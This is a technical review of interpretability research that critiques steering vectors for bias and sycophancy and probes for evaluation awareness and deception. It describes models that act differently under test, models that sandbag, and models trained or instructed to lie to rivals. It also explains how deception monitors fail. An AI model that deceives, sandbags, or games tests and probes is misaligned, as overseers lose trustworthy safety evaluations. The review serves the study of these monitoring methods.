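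BBQ has a separate score for each type of context. Let d be the share of biased answers among all answers that name a person. The disambiguated score is 2d − 1, which is 0 without bias and 1 if every such answer is biased. The ambiguous score multiplies the same quantity, measured on ambiguous items, by the error rate. But an error on an ambiguous item means naming a person, so the error rate is also the answer rate. If u is the share of "unknown" answers, then

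ambiguous score = (1 − u) × (2d − 1)

If d is 0.70 and the model chooses "unknown" 10% of the time, the score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If steering raises u to 50% and d to 0.75, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score has improved even though the answers that name a person have become more biased.

Li and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B on 28,824 BBQ items in 11 categories. The ambiguous score fell in every category, by 0.143 on average. The disambiguated score fell in only eight categories and rose for age and religion, with an average drop of 0.020 across all 11. The table shows four categories before and after steering. Its fourth column is the result of the formula above with the new answer rate and the same d.

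| Category | Answer rate | Ambiguous score | Expected from answer rate alone | Disambiguated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.892 → 0.542 | 0.373 → 0.020 | 0.227 | 0.065 → 0.019 |
| Age | 0.979 → 0.652 | 0.344 → 0.101 | 0.229 | 0.007 → 0.027 |
| Nationality | 0.913 → 0.872 | 0.112 → 0.011 | 0.107 | −0.013 → −0.040 |
| Religion | 0.845 → 0.485 | 0.075 → 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.017 → 0.075 |

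The change in answer rate explains only part of the improvement. Over all 11 categories, it alone would have lowered the ambiguous score by 0.042, about 30% of the actual drop. For religion, it alone would have reduced the score to 0.043, but the score barely changed because the remaining answers became more biased. Li and colleagues also measured the rate of stereotyped answers in 99 combinations of settings. The change in answer rate accounted for a median of 4% of the total effect, but for more than half of the effect in 17% of the combinations.

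In six categories, steering switched 23.1% of ambiguous items to "unknown", which is the right answer for them, but also 20.8% of disambiguated items, where "unknown" is wrong. On ambiguous age questions, an instruction to abstain, without any steering, lowered the rate of stereotyped answers from 0.521 to 0.324. Steering lowered it only to 0.396 and produced more "unknown" answers.

Reporting the disambiguated score alone is not enough either, because steering changes which questions the model answers. If the questions it stops answering are mainly ones that elicited little bias, the score rises even if the remaining answers stay the same. Li and colleagues corrected for this by calculating the steered score for each question template and weighting the templates by their share of answered questions before steering. In one comparison, the disambiguated score had risen from 0.029 to 0.115,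 and the correction reduced the second figure to 0.068. About 55% of the apparent increase in bias therefore came from a change in the mix of templates. The correction does not account for changes in which questions the model answers within a template.

The team also designed a vector intended not to change the answer rate, using a method they call gradient-constrained direction design (GCD). The method starts from the gradient that favours the non-stereotyped option over the stereotyped one and removes the component along the gradient of the "unknown" logit. On held-out templates, the original vector raised the share of "unknown" answers by 7.1 percentage points, while the GCD vector lowered it by 0.5 points. The GCD vector also lowered the rate of stereotyped answers among answered items by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.004 for the original vector.

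The second comparison overstates GCD's advantage. The original vector's average is small because large opposite effects cancel, from −0.160 for disability to +0.283 for socioeconomic status. GCD's effects were generally smaller but more consistent. Gradient vectors that kept the "unknown" component did about as well on the age questions, so removing it does not explain the improvement. In Llama-3.2-3B, where the original vector hardly affected the answer rate, GCD slightly strengthened the preference for stereotyped answers.

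The Llama scores can be misread in another way, because a lower score doesn't always mean less bias. The original vector lowered the disambiguated score in all six categories tested, which Li and colleagues describe as a genuine change in preference. But in five of them, the score ended further from zero than it began, meaning the model had acquired a larger bias in the opposite direction. In one category, for example, the score went from 0.093 to −0.313.

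### Testing both sides of an opinion

A vector meant to reduce sycophancy should make a model defer less to the user, but it could also make it disagree with everything. To distinguish these effects, *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) presented Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. For example, the user said "I think: Cats are better pets than dogs" or the reverse, and asked for a yes or no and an explanation. Agreement with both sides indicates sycophancy, while agreement with only one may reflect a stable opinion. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, and 16% of the time that movies are better than books.

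Buchan made the steering vector by subtracting the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement. At strength 2, it reduced agreement by 89% on the topics where the model had agreed with both sides. It also reduced agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%. Testing only the false claims would have hidden this side effect, because the model almost never agreed that the Earth was flat even without steering. The side effect is unsurprising because the agreement examples included agreement with true statements.

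Agreement fell by only 14% on facts whose starting agreement rate was close to that of the sycophantic topics (96% and 93%). Buchan argues that this rules out a uniform push towards disagreement. However, similar agreement rates can come from very different margins. If "yes" leads "no" by 3 logits on cats and dogs and by 6 on the shape of the Earth, the model agrees 95% and 99.8% of the time, a difference that is hard to detect with 20 trials. Lowering both margins by 5 reduces agreement to 12% and 73%, close to the 9% and 72% that Buchan measured in a separate test at the same strength. A uniform push could therefore produce most of the gap.

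A random vector produced a gap of only 7 percentage points, compared with 75 for the real one. This makes a generic disturbance unlikely, but a vector that only made "yes" less likely would also have beaten the random one. Changing the conversation gives more direct evidence of a general push away from "yes". The original prompt cast the model as a friend in a casual chat. Without that framing, agreement on three of the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% before any steering. This left almost no sycophancy to reduce, yet at strength 1 the vector lowered agreement with three true statements from 100% to 70%.

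The dual-stance test can't distinguish a change in agreement from a change in the tendency to answer "yes", because agreeing always meant answering "yes". Asking "Do you disagree?" in half the conversations would separate the two.

Buchan also tested whether the model represents sycophantic and factual agreement differently, using a version of the shuffled-label comparison. The principal components of the two groups had a similarity of 0.153, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones 0. Random splits of the pooled activations averaged 0.317. However, the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model generated anything, so repeated trials of one prompt should have produced nearly identical activations. The 203 activations represent only about 20 different prompts, and random splits put copies of the same prompt in both groups, which raises their similarity.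 Random splits that keep each topic within one group would be a fairer comparison.

### Response validity at high strength

A strength sweep shows whether an effect appears before the model's output breaks down. Buchan varied the strength from 0 to 4 and tracked the share of valid responses. In every item category, this share stayed above 88% up to strength 2 but was below 68% at strength 4. Sycophantic agreement had already fallen below 50% at strength 0.5, so the effect didn't depend on broken output.

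Buchan excluded unparseable responses from the agreement rates, so the rate for all responses is less certain when more of them are invalid. If 32% of responses are invalid and 10% of the valid ones express agreement, the rate for all responses could be between 7% and 39%. If 12% are invalid, the same 10% gives a range of 9% to 21%.

Multiple-choice scoring hides this kind of breakdown because one option always scores highest. Li and colleagues therefore measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their results for the original vector in Qwen2.5-7B follow.

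| Strength | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 14.6 | 0.535 |
| 4 | 22.6 | 0.525 |
| 8 | 101.3 | 0.425 |

The BBQ results in the 11 categories come from steering at strength 8, so part of the change in bias scores may reflect a badly impaired model. At the same strength, GCD raised perplexity only to 12.8 and left MMLU accuracy at 0.538. Its smaller effects are therefore easier to interpret, but the two vectors did not disturb the model equally.

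## Probes that detect the format of a prompt

A probe, like a steering vector, can depend on the format of its training examples. Researchers have studied this most closely in probes for evaluation awareness, a model's internal distinction between being tested and being used. If a model behaves better during tests than in ordinary use, safety tests will overstate its safety, so a reliable probe for this distinction would be useful. But tests and ordinary requests usually differ in format, and a probe may detect only that difference.

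### Why tests are easy to recognise

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) includes a pair of prompts that both ask for the probability of drawing a heart from a deck of cards. The test version begins with "Task:", lists four options in square brackets and ends with "Answer:". In the ordinary version, someone is adding an exercise to a tutoring app and wants to check the solution first. The prompts differ in layout, tone and background detail as well as purpose, and a probe could use any of these differences to separate them.

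Several later studies use the method from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). As in CAA, the probe is an average difference between paired answers, here "Yes" and "No" to questions such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best probes by their AUROC on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which contains test prompts and deployment prompts. They also compared the probes with random directions and with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens.

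These comparisons leave out the most obvious difference between the prompts. Noël (2026) points out in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* that the test prompts in that part of SAD are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are real user requests. Noël found that surface form alone largely separates the two groups, and that even a direction with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial fraction of each published score. A high AUROC on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects evaluation awareness.

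### Crossing format with purpose

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, March 2026) separated format from purpose with a 2×2 design, which includes every combination of the two.

| Format | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | opening lines of MuTual dialogues | ShareGPT messages |

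MMLU, ARC and GSM8K are benchmarks of general knowledge, school science and arithmetic. ShareGPT is a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, and MuTual is a benchmark of reasoning about dialogues. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, produced the prompts for the top right cell. It sorted the ShareGPT messages by the benchmark they could fit, then rewrote the suitable ones, with instructions to keep the original task and not to mention an evaluation.

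Devbunova trained logistic-regression probes on the last prompt token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions, labelled as tests, and ShareGPT messages, labelled as ordinary use. The paired probe was trained on all four cells, labelled by purpose. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24, and the shares expected from a perfect format detector and a perfect purpose detector.

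| Probe | Benchmark tests | Conversational tests | Ordinary messages | Rewritten messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Perfect format detector | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Perfect purpose detector | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The standard probe behaved almost exactly like a format detector at every layer reported, from 8 to 31. Tone doesn't explain this, because when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ordinary messages in a formal, academic tone but left them free-form, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

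The 0% on conversational tests is weaker evidence of a format detector than the 94.5%. Devbunova used only the first line of each MuTual dialogue and calls the result a proxy. Without the rest of the dialogue and the question, such a line may contain nothing to suggest a test, so even a probe that perfectly detected what the model knew about its situation might classify it as ordinary use.

### Matching lengths and removing answers

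The median benchmark question was originally 248 characters long and the median ShareGPT message was 113, so a probe could have separated them by length. Devbunova prevented this with histogram matching. She divided the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length, then sampled as many ShareGPT messages in each length range as there were benchmark questions. This left 1,076 prompts in each group.

The matching covers only the two groups that the standard probe was trained on. The rewritten messages were slightly longer, and the MuTual lines were shorter. Length can still be a clue for the paired probe, because a very short free-form prompt is more likely to come from MuTual and so to be labeled "test".

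When rewriting the messages, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes included an answer, for example by filling in an "Answer:" field. The standard probe classified 55–70% of the rewritten messages as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94–95% afterwards. The answers had therefore hidden part of the format effect, possibly because the probe reads the last token, where a prompt with a completed answer differs from a benchmark question that still needs one.

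### Purpose or dataset

The paired probe seems to fix the problem, but it could score well by recognizing each prompt's source instead of its purpose. Devbunova randomly assigned 80% of the prompts to training and 20% to testing, so both sets contain prompts from the same sources. The probe could have learned to label prompts from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual as "test", and ShareGPT prompts and DeepSeek's rewrites as "ordinary use".

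A linear probe can learn such a rule easily. Let s be the probe's score for the average activation of a cell. If the activations consisted only of a format part and a purpose part that add together, then

s(benchmark test) + s(ordinary message) = s(conversational test) + s(rewritten message)

In that case, no linear probe could put the first two averages above its threshold and the last two below it. But real sources also differ in topic, length and wording, so the equation may not hold. With thousands of activation dimensions, a linear probe can usually divide four distinct clusters into any two groups.

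An easy check is therefore to train a probe on the meaningless grouping in the equation. If that probe did nearly as well as the paired probe, the paired probe's success would show little more than that the four sources are easy to tell apart.

Devbunova applied both probes to 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks that were absent from training. Neither probe classified any of the requests as a test, although the paired probe recognised every conversational test from a familiar source. This suggests that the probe detects datasets but doesn't prove it, because the model may also process a harmful request in plain language as a real user's request. Devbunova concludes only that such probes are not general safety monitors.

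A held-out-source test would settle the question. Researchers would train the paired probe as before, then test it on four new sources:

- benchmark questions from a different benchmark
- complete conversational tests from a different dialogue dataset
- ordinary messages from a different collection of chats
- rewrites of those messages by a model other than DeepSeek-V3

They should also have the rewriting model rephrase the genuine benchmark questions, because otherwise its writing style marks a prompt as ordinary use. The probe's results should then stay close to those in the table if it detects purpose, but become much worse if it detects which dataset a prompt came from. In that case, the rates for each cell would show whether the probe is detecting format again.

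### Tests with new sources so far

Two studies come close to this test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained probes on separate contrastive prompts and applied them to Devbunova's dataset. The best layer in each of ten Gemma models reached an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.75. These figures are above chance but optimistic, because each is the highest among 25 to 47 layers on the test data itself. Averaged over all layers and models, the AUROC was 0.51. If the probes detect purpose at all, they do so in a few layers and much less reliably than the paired probe's results suggest.

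In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) made a direction from 16 pairs of short prompts, in which the model reads that it is talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They tested it on real conversations from WildChat and questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark, neither of which had supplied training examples. In all six models (7 to 49 billion parameters), the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, but it was below 0.5 at several other layers, especially in the Olmo models. The study didn't vary format independently of purpose, so the direction may still respond to some other difference between MASK questions and chat messages.

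Nayan and colleagues also tested a probe on rewritten prompts, and argue from the results that the internal signal does not depend on format. In Gemma-2-9B, the rewrites lowered the model's accuracy at recognising tests in SAD from 0.575 to as little as 0.338, while a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. But the rewrites added the same text to every prompt, such as a demand for an answer in JSON, so multiple-choice questions still differed in format from user requests. A probe that detected only this difference would also have kept a high AUROC.

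### Whether larger models rely less on format

In September 2026, Singh and Chaudhary reported that small models recognise tests by their format, while larger ones increasingly use context. They tested Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, Phi-3 Mini and Medium, and Llama-3 8B. The models labelled prompts from SAD, GSM8K and WildChat as tests or non-tests and generated an explanation for each label. Llama-3.3-70B then sorted the explanations into categories.

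| Reason given | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Phi-3 Mini | Phi-3 Medium | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task formatting | 43.5% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| Synthetic inputs | 52.5% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 51.5% | 32.0% | 39.0% |
| Meta-reasoning | 0.5% | 2.0% | 17.5% | 2.0% | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| Memorisation | 1.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 17.5% | 5.5% |

"Task formatting" covers layout, such as lettered options. "Synthetic inputs" means artificial names or simplified data. "Meta-reasoning" means inferring the purpose of the prompt, and "memorisation" means recognising a known benchmark.

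The table supports a narrower claim than the title. Singh and Chaudhary group the first two categories as structural cues, whose combined share fell from over 90% in the small models to 60–66% in Gemma 3 12B and Phi-3 Medium. But most of the drop was in synthetic inputs, which concern content more than format. The share for task formatting fell by only 2 points between Gemma 3 4B and 12B. About half of what replaced the structural cues was memorisation, which doesn't require understanding context either. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that the reasons a model gives may differ from what determined its answer.

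For the two Phi-3 models, they also used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input token contributed to the answer. For token i with embedding x_i (the vector with which it enters the model),

contribution = x_i · (average gradient of the logit difference with respect to x_i)

The logit difference is between "Evaluation" and "Deployment", and the average is over 50 steps from an all-zero input to the real one. The 5% of tokens with the largest contributions made up about 70% of the total in Phi-3 Mini and 45% in Phi-3 Medium. Singh and Chaudhary interpret the lower share in Phi-3 Medium as a shift from isolated format cues to the whole context. However, concentration doesn't distinguish format from content, because a single content word such as "exam" could account for most of the total, and a layout can extend over many tokens.

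The probes don't provide independent support. They were built from 204 contrastive prompts with A/B answers, using the activation at the closing parenthesis of the chosen answer, such as the one in "(A)". As in CAA, the answer letter is therefore part of the input. The contrast is also between claiming and denying knowledge of a test, not between being tested and not being tested.

On SAD, the best AUROC rose from 0.61 in Gemma 3 1B to 0.75 in 4B and 0.79 in 12B. Since format separates the two groups in SAD, the rise could equally mean that larger models represent format more clearly. In Phi-3 Medium, the strongest separation was in the wrong direction, with an AUROC of 0.22 at three layers. Singh and Chaudhary plotted the AUROC's distance from 0.5, which hides the reversal.

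Their best evidence comes from changing the prompts. An editing model rewrote 200 prompts that looked strongly like tests so that they resembled ordinary requests. The edits changed the classification of fewer prompts in the larger models, with 59.5% changing in Phi-3 Mini and 48.0% in Phi-3 Medium, and 56.0% in Gemma 3 4B and 40.5% in Gemma 3 12B. Gemma 3 1B, at 46.5%, doesn't fit this trend. The edits also added realistic names and background, so they changed more than the format.

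The models' answers on Devbunova's dataset do not show the same shift. Nayan and colleagues asked 32 model variants to classify the dataset's prompts, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B had the highest AUROC, 0.622. Gemma-2-9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on this dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models correctly classified over 90% of the benchmark tests but almost none of the ordinary requests in benchmark format, much like Devbunova's standard probe. Models of this size can evidently still rely heavily on format.

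Format alone perfectly separates the standard probe's two training groups, so nothing in the probe's training favours purpose over format. That would still be true with a larger model that understood context better. The probe's failure therefore doesn't show what information the models use.

### The wording behind a size trend

Researchers also disagree about whether probe scores rise with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that the scores rise predictably. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found irregular or falling scores within model families. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best-scoring layer was late in the smaller models and early in the larger ones. Comparing models at the same relative depth could therefore make the signal seem to weaken with size when it has only moved to an earlier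 layer.

Noël showed that the wording of the training prompts can make a probe's score either rise or fall with model size. He wrote six ways to present a prompt as a test and six to present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the tasks identical. For each pair, he made a probe direction in four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The score was the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 across all layers. When he paired one test wording with three different ordinary-use wordings, the correlations between the score and the logarithm of model size were +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

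Correlations across four models can easily arise by chance, but the slopes for each wording were similar when Noël recalculated them on separate halves of the test items. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Much more came from how each model responded to each wording, so averaging over many wordings would help, but adding test items would make little difference.

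The directions also depended on the wording. Directions made from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions made from different wordings. Each probe measures the contrast between its own prompts very precisely, but that need not be the general contrast between testing and use.

### Averaging over a response

Deception probes have similar problems with format, and these can depend on which tokens the probe reads. Many deception probes average the activations over a whole response. Because a linear probe's score is a weighted sum, the score of the average equals the average of the token scores:

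w · (h₁ + … + h_T)/T = (w·h₁ + … + w·h_T)/T

Suppose a response has 90 tokens of reasoning that each score −1, followed by 10 tokens of answer that each score +2. The average over the whole response is −0.7, but the average over the last four tokens is +2. When a long response is in an unfamiliar format, its reasoning tokens can outweigh its answer tokens in the overall average.

An experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct measured how much it matters which tokens a probe averages over. The experimenter trained probes on 287 honest and deceptive role-playing responses, written as free dialogue. One probe averaged over the whole response, and another, trained separately, averaged over the last four tokens. The test data were 912 honest and sandbagging responses to multiple-choice questions. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test.

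The experimenter then replaced each test response with a fixed sentence that stated only the selected answer and scored it with the same probes.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same template raised one AUROC and lowered the other. The changes differ by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448), or by 0.395 after the experimenter corrected an error in the training responses. The whole-response probe's AUROC of 0.221 means that it mostly ranked the original responses backwards.

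The template removed both the layout and the reasoning that the sandbagging labels were based on, so the result doesn't show that layout caused this reversal. In earlier tests on two other models, removing only the markup tags made little difference. With the template, both AUROCs were still below 0.5, so neither way of averaging produced a working detector.

The source of the questions is also a confound. A score based only on each question's source dataset reached an AUROC of 0.946, far above any of the probes. Both changes also appeared within each dataset, but one dataset had only 21 deceptive examples and another only 29 honest ones. A test in which the source doesn't predict the label would be more informative, as with Devbunova's paired probe.

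### Training on several styles

Varying the format of the training prompts should make format a less useful shortcut for a probe. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, May 2026) tested this on Gemma 3 models. The models answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. Probes on the last token of the response separated the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

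Kumar then added a style instruction to both prompts, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate." The other styles were Shakespearean, childlike, academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. Kumar did not retrain the probes, and their average AUROC over the eight styles fell to 0.652 in the 1B model, 0.759 in 4B, 0.609 in 12B and 0.485 in 27B. Kumar suggests that the larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, and that this overwrites the surface cues the probes had learned.

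For the 4B and 27B models, Kumar trained new probes on the original data plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The table shows the average AUROC on those held-out styles. The first column comes from the original experiment and the other two from the new one.

| Model | Plain training, original experiment | Plain training, new experiment | Style-varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
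| Gemma 3 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

With style-varied training, the AUROC recovered to about 0.98, but most of the recovery in the 27B model had another cause. A probe trained only on plain responses already reached 0.921 in the new experiment, in which Kumar read layer 34 instead of layer 27. That accounts for 0.436 of the total gain of 0.498. Within the new experiment, which offers a fairer comparison, varied styles raised the AUROC by about 0.06 in both models. This is still useful, since it removed about three quarters of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

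The larger model's apparent fragility more likely came from the choice of layer than from narrow training data, which is Kumar's explanation. In the new experiment, the 27B model was as robust as the 4B model even with plain training. The style-varied training may still have helped indirectly, because Kumar chose the new layer during that training.

The style-varied probes are robust to style, but they may not detect lying. Between 29% and 41% of the responses labelled deceptive contained the correct answer because the model had failed to lie. In the two models where Kumar checked, the original probes separated these failed lies from honest responses as well as they separated real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. The probes may have detected the instruction to lie, which was present in every style.

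## Probes whose training labels fit two interpretations

In Kumar's data, lies and instructions to lie usually occurred together. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which two labels agree on every training example. A probe trained on such data can make it seem that a model no longer represents the truth, even though the truth can still be read from its activations.

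### A game with an ally and a rival

In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be the model's ally or rival, assigns a letter to each value, and asks for the bit. The model answers with one letter, which should stand for the secret bit if the user is an ally and for its opposite if the user is a rival.

In one pair of trials, the secret bit is 1, and the code uses L for 0 and K for 1. The two prompts differ only in whether they contain the word "ally" or "rival".

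| Label | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | K | L |
| Actual answer | depends on the model | depends on the model |

The actual answer is the more probable of the two letters under the model, converted back into a bit. It matches the prescribed answer only when the model plays the game correctly.

### One probe with two readings

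A researcher might train a truth probe only on ally trials because the model should be honest on those trials. The prescribed answer on ally trials is the true bit, so training a probe for the prescribed answer on the same trials uses the same activations and labels and produces the same weights.

On rival trials, the two labels are opposites. The AUROC for truth measures how often a trial with true bit 1 outscores one with true bit 0, and the AUROC for the prescribed answer measures how often the reverse happens. If ties count as half, the two sum to one:

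AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

A probe that scores 0.1 as a truth probe scores 0.9 as a prescribed-answer probe. This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model and layer. Jayabahu confirmed it in 751 combinations of layer and experimental setup, but this only checks that the code works.

A probe trained on labels that are identical under both interpretations can score an AUROC far below 0.5 on deceptive trials because it follows the model's answer, which is false. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model hides the truth or no longer represents it. Published deception probes have also scored below chance, with an AUROC of 0.374 in one experiment from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Jayabahu doesn't claim that identical labels caused that result, only that a score below chance can't establish that the model no longer represents the truth.

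### Redrawing the letters

In a simpler version of the game, the model answers with the digit. On ally trials, the token the model should output is then also the true bit, so it acts as a third label that coincides with the other two. A probe at the pre-answer position could succeed just by detecting the next token.

Jayabahu redrew the letters and their meanings on every trial so that a probe that only detects the upcoming letter could not predict the true bit. For example, K might stand for 1 in one trial and for 0 in another. The correlation between the prescribed answer and the alphabetical order of its letter was close to zero, between −0.048 and −0.012.

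The activations still contain the letter. In Mistral-7B, a probe trained to detect the prescribed letter reached an AUROC of 0.975 at the final layer, compared with 1.000 for a truth probe at the same layer. Redrawing the letters separates the letter from the answer but leaves the answer confounded with the truth, because an honest answer to an ally is true under any code.

### Control tasks solve a different problem

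*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test of whether a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity to learn. The paper's probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag.

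They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the second could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorising words.

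Two papers criticise the control-task test. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is unlike natural language because the ideal model for it is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

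High selectivity on a control task can't show which property a probe detects when two properties have the same labels. Suppose the ally-only probe is right on 100% of held-out ally trials and on 50% with random labels. Its selectivity, the difference between those accuracies, is 50 points whether the researcher calls it a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property, but on ally trials that property could be either truth or the prescribed answer.

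### Training on both kinds of trial

Adding rival trials labelled with the true bit to the training data removes the ambiguity, because truth and the prescribed answer then differ on about half the examples. Format-balanced training uses the same idea.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on the game with reinforcement learning. With an ally, the reward was +1 for telling the truth and −1 for lying. With a rival, it was +1.5 for lying and −2 for telling the truth. In each of three training runs, the model learned to lie on every rival trial that Jayabahu evaluated. A probe trained only on ally trials then had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 in all three runs.

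The table compares these results with those from other models, including two that were instructed to deceive rivals rather than trained with rewards. Some of the reward-trained models were trained with different settings. All AUROCs are for truth on held-out rival trials.

| Model | How it learned to lie | Lies to rivals | Ally-only probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
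| Llama-3.1-8B | reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second setting | reward | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The true bit is readable even when the probe scores 0.006, since reversing the probe's sign would give 0.994. But a researcher with only ally trials cannot know that the sign needs reversing.

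The mixed probe isn't the ally-only probe with its sign reversed. A reversed probe would get the ally trials wrong, and its direction would have a cosine similarity of −1 with the ally-only direction. In the four reward-trained models that Jayabahu compared, the similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer. The mixed probe also can't succeed by using a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role, because the true bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals.

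The mixed probe had 700 training examples and the ally-only probe about 350, so Jayabahu can't say how much of the gain came from separating the labels. More ally trials might change which direction the regression finds, even though they could never make the labels differ. Training the mixed probe on 175 trials of each kind would settle this by making the training sets about the same size. Each test set also had only about 150 rival trials, so a score of 1.000 means the probe ranked those trials perfectly but doesn't guarantee the same result on new ones.

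### Why some probes do not invert

The last two models in the table did not learn the game. They told allies the truth but gave rivals the same answer on every trial, whatever the true bit was. The Llama model, for example, always told rivals that the bit was 1. This was false about half the time, so its lying rate of 46.5% could be mistaken for that of a model that had partly learned to deceive. The letter check did not catch this, because a model that always answers 1 still prints different letters when the code changes. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting the lying rate separately for each value of the true bit.

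The ally-only probe scored 0.815 and 0.969 in these two cases, which fits neither of two possible explanations of what it detects. If it followed the prescribed answer, it would score near 0, because the prescribed answer to a rival is still the opposite of the truth. If it followed only the actual answer, it would score near 0.5, because that answer never changes.

They do fit a mixture. Suppose that the true bit t and the actual answer e each take the values +1 and −1, and that the probe's score is

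score = x·t + y·e

with positive weights x and y. On ally trials, e equals t, and the probe is always right. On rival trials where the model lies, e equals −t, so the score is (x − y)·t, which ranks the trials backwards if y is larger than x. If the answer to rivals is constant, y·e is constant too, and x·t ranks the trials correctly.

*Truth is Universal* (2024) found that a truth direction trained only on affirmative statements combines two directions. One points from false to true for all statements. The other does so for affirmative statements but points from true to false for negated ones. The combined direction therefore works on affirmative statements and fails on negated ones.

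Another of Jayabahu's models also fits the mixture. In the version without letters, an instructed Mistral-7B lied to rivals on every trial, but its ally-only probe scored 0.970. This model told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so its actual answer predicted the training labels poorly and was of little use to the probe. The prescribed answer matched the labels perfectly, but the probe didn't track it.

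The result for the instructed Gemma model is harder to explain. The model lied on 79.7% of rival trials, so a probe that detected only the actual answer should have scored about 0.20, and one that also partly detected the truth should have scored higher. The probe scored 0.015. It may detect how strongly the model leans towards each answer, and the model may lean only slightly towards the truth when it fails to lie. The direct test would be to compare the prescribed and actual answers on trials where the model made errors, but Jayabahu did not do this.

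### Choosing an earlier layer

If the answer causes the inversion, the probe should work better in layers before the model's answer is fixed. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the ally-only probe worked well through layer 16 of 42. In one training run, its score fell to 0.354 by layer 26 and to 0.000 by layer 29.

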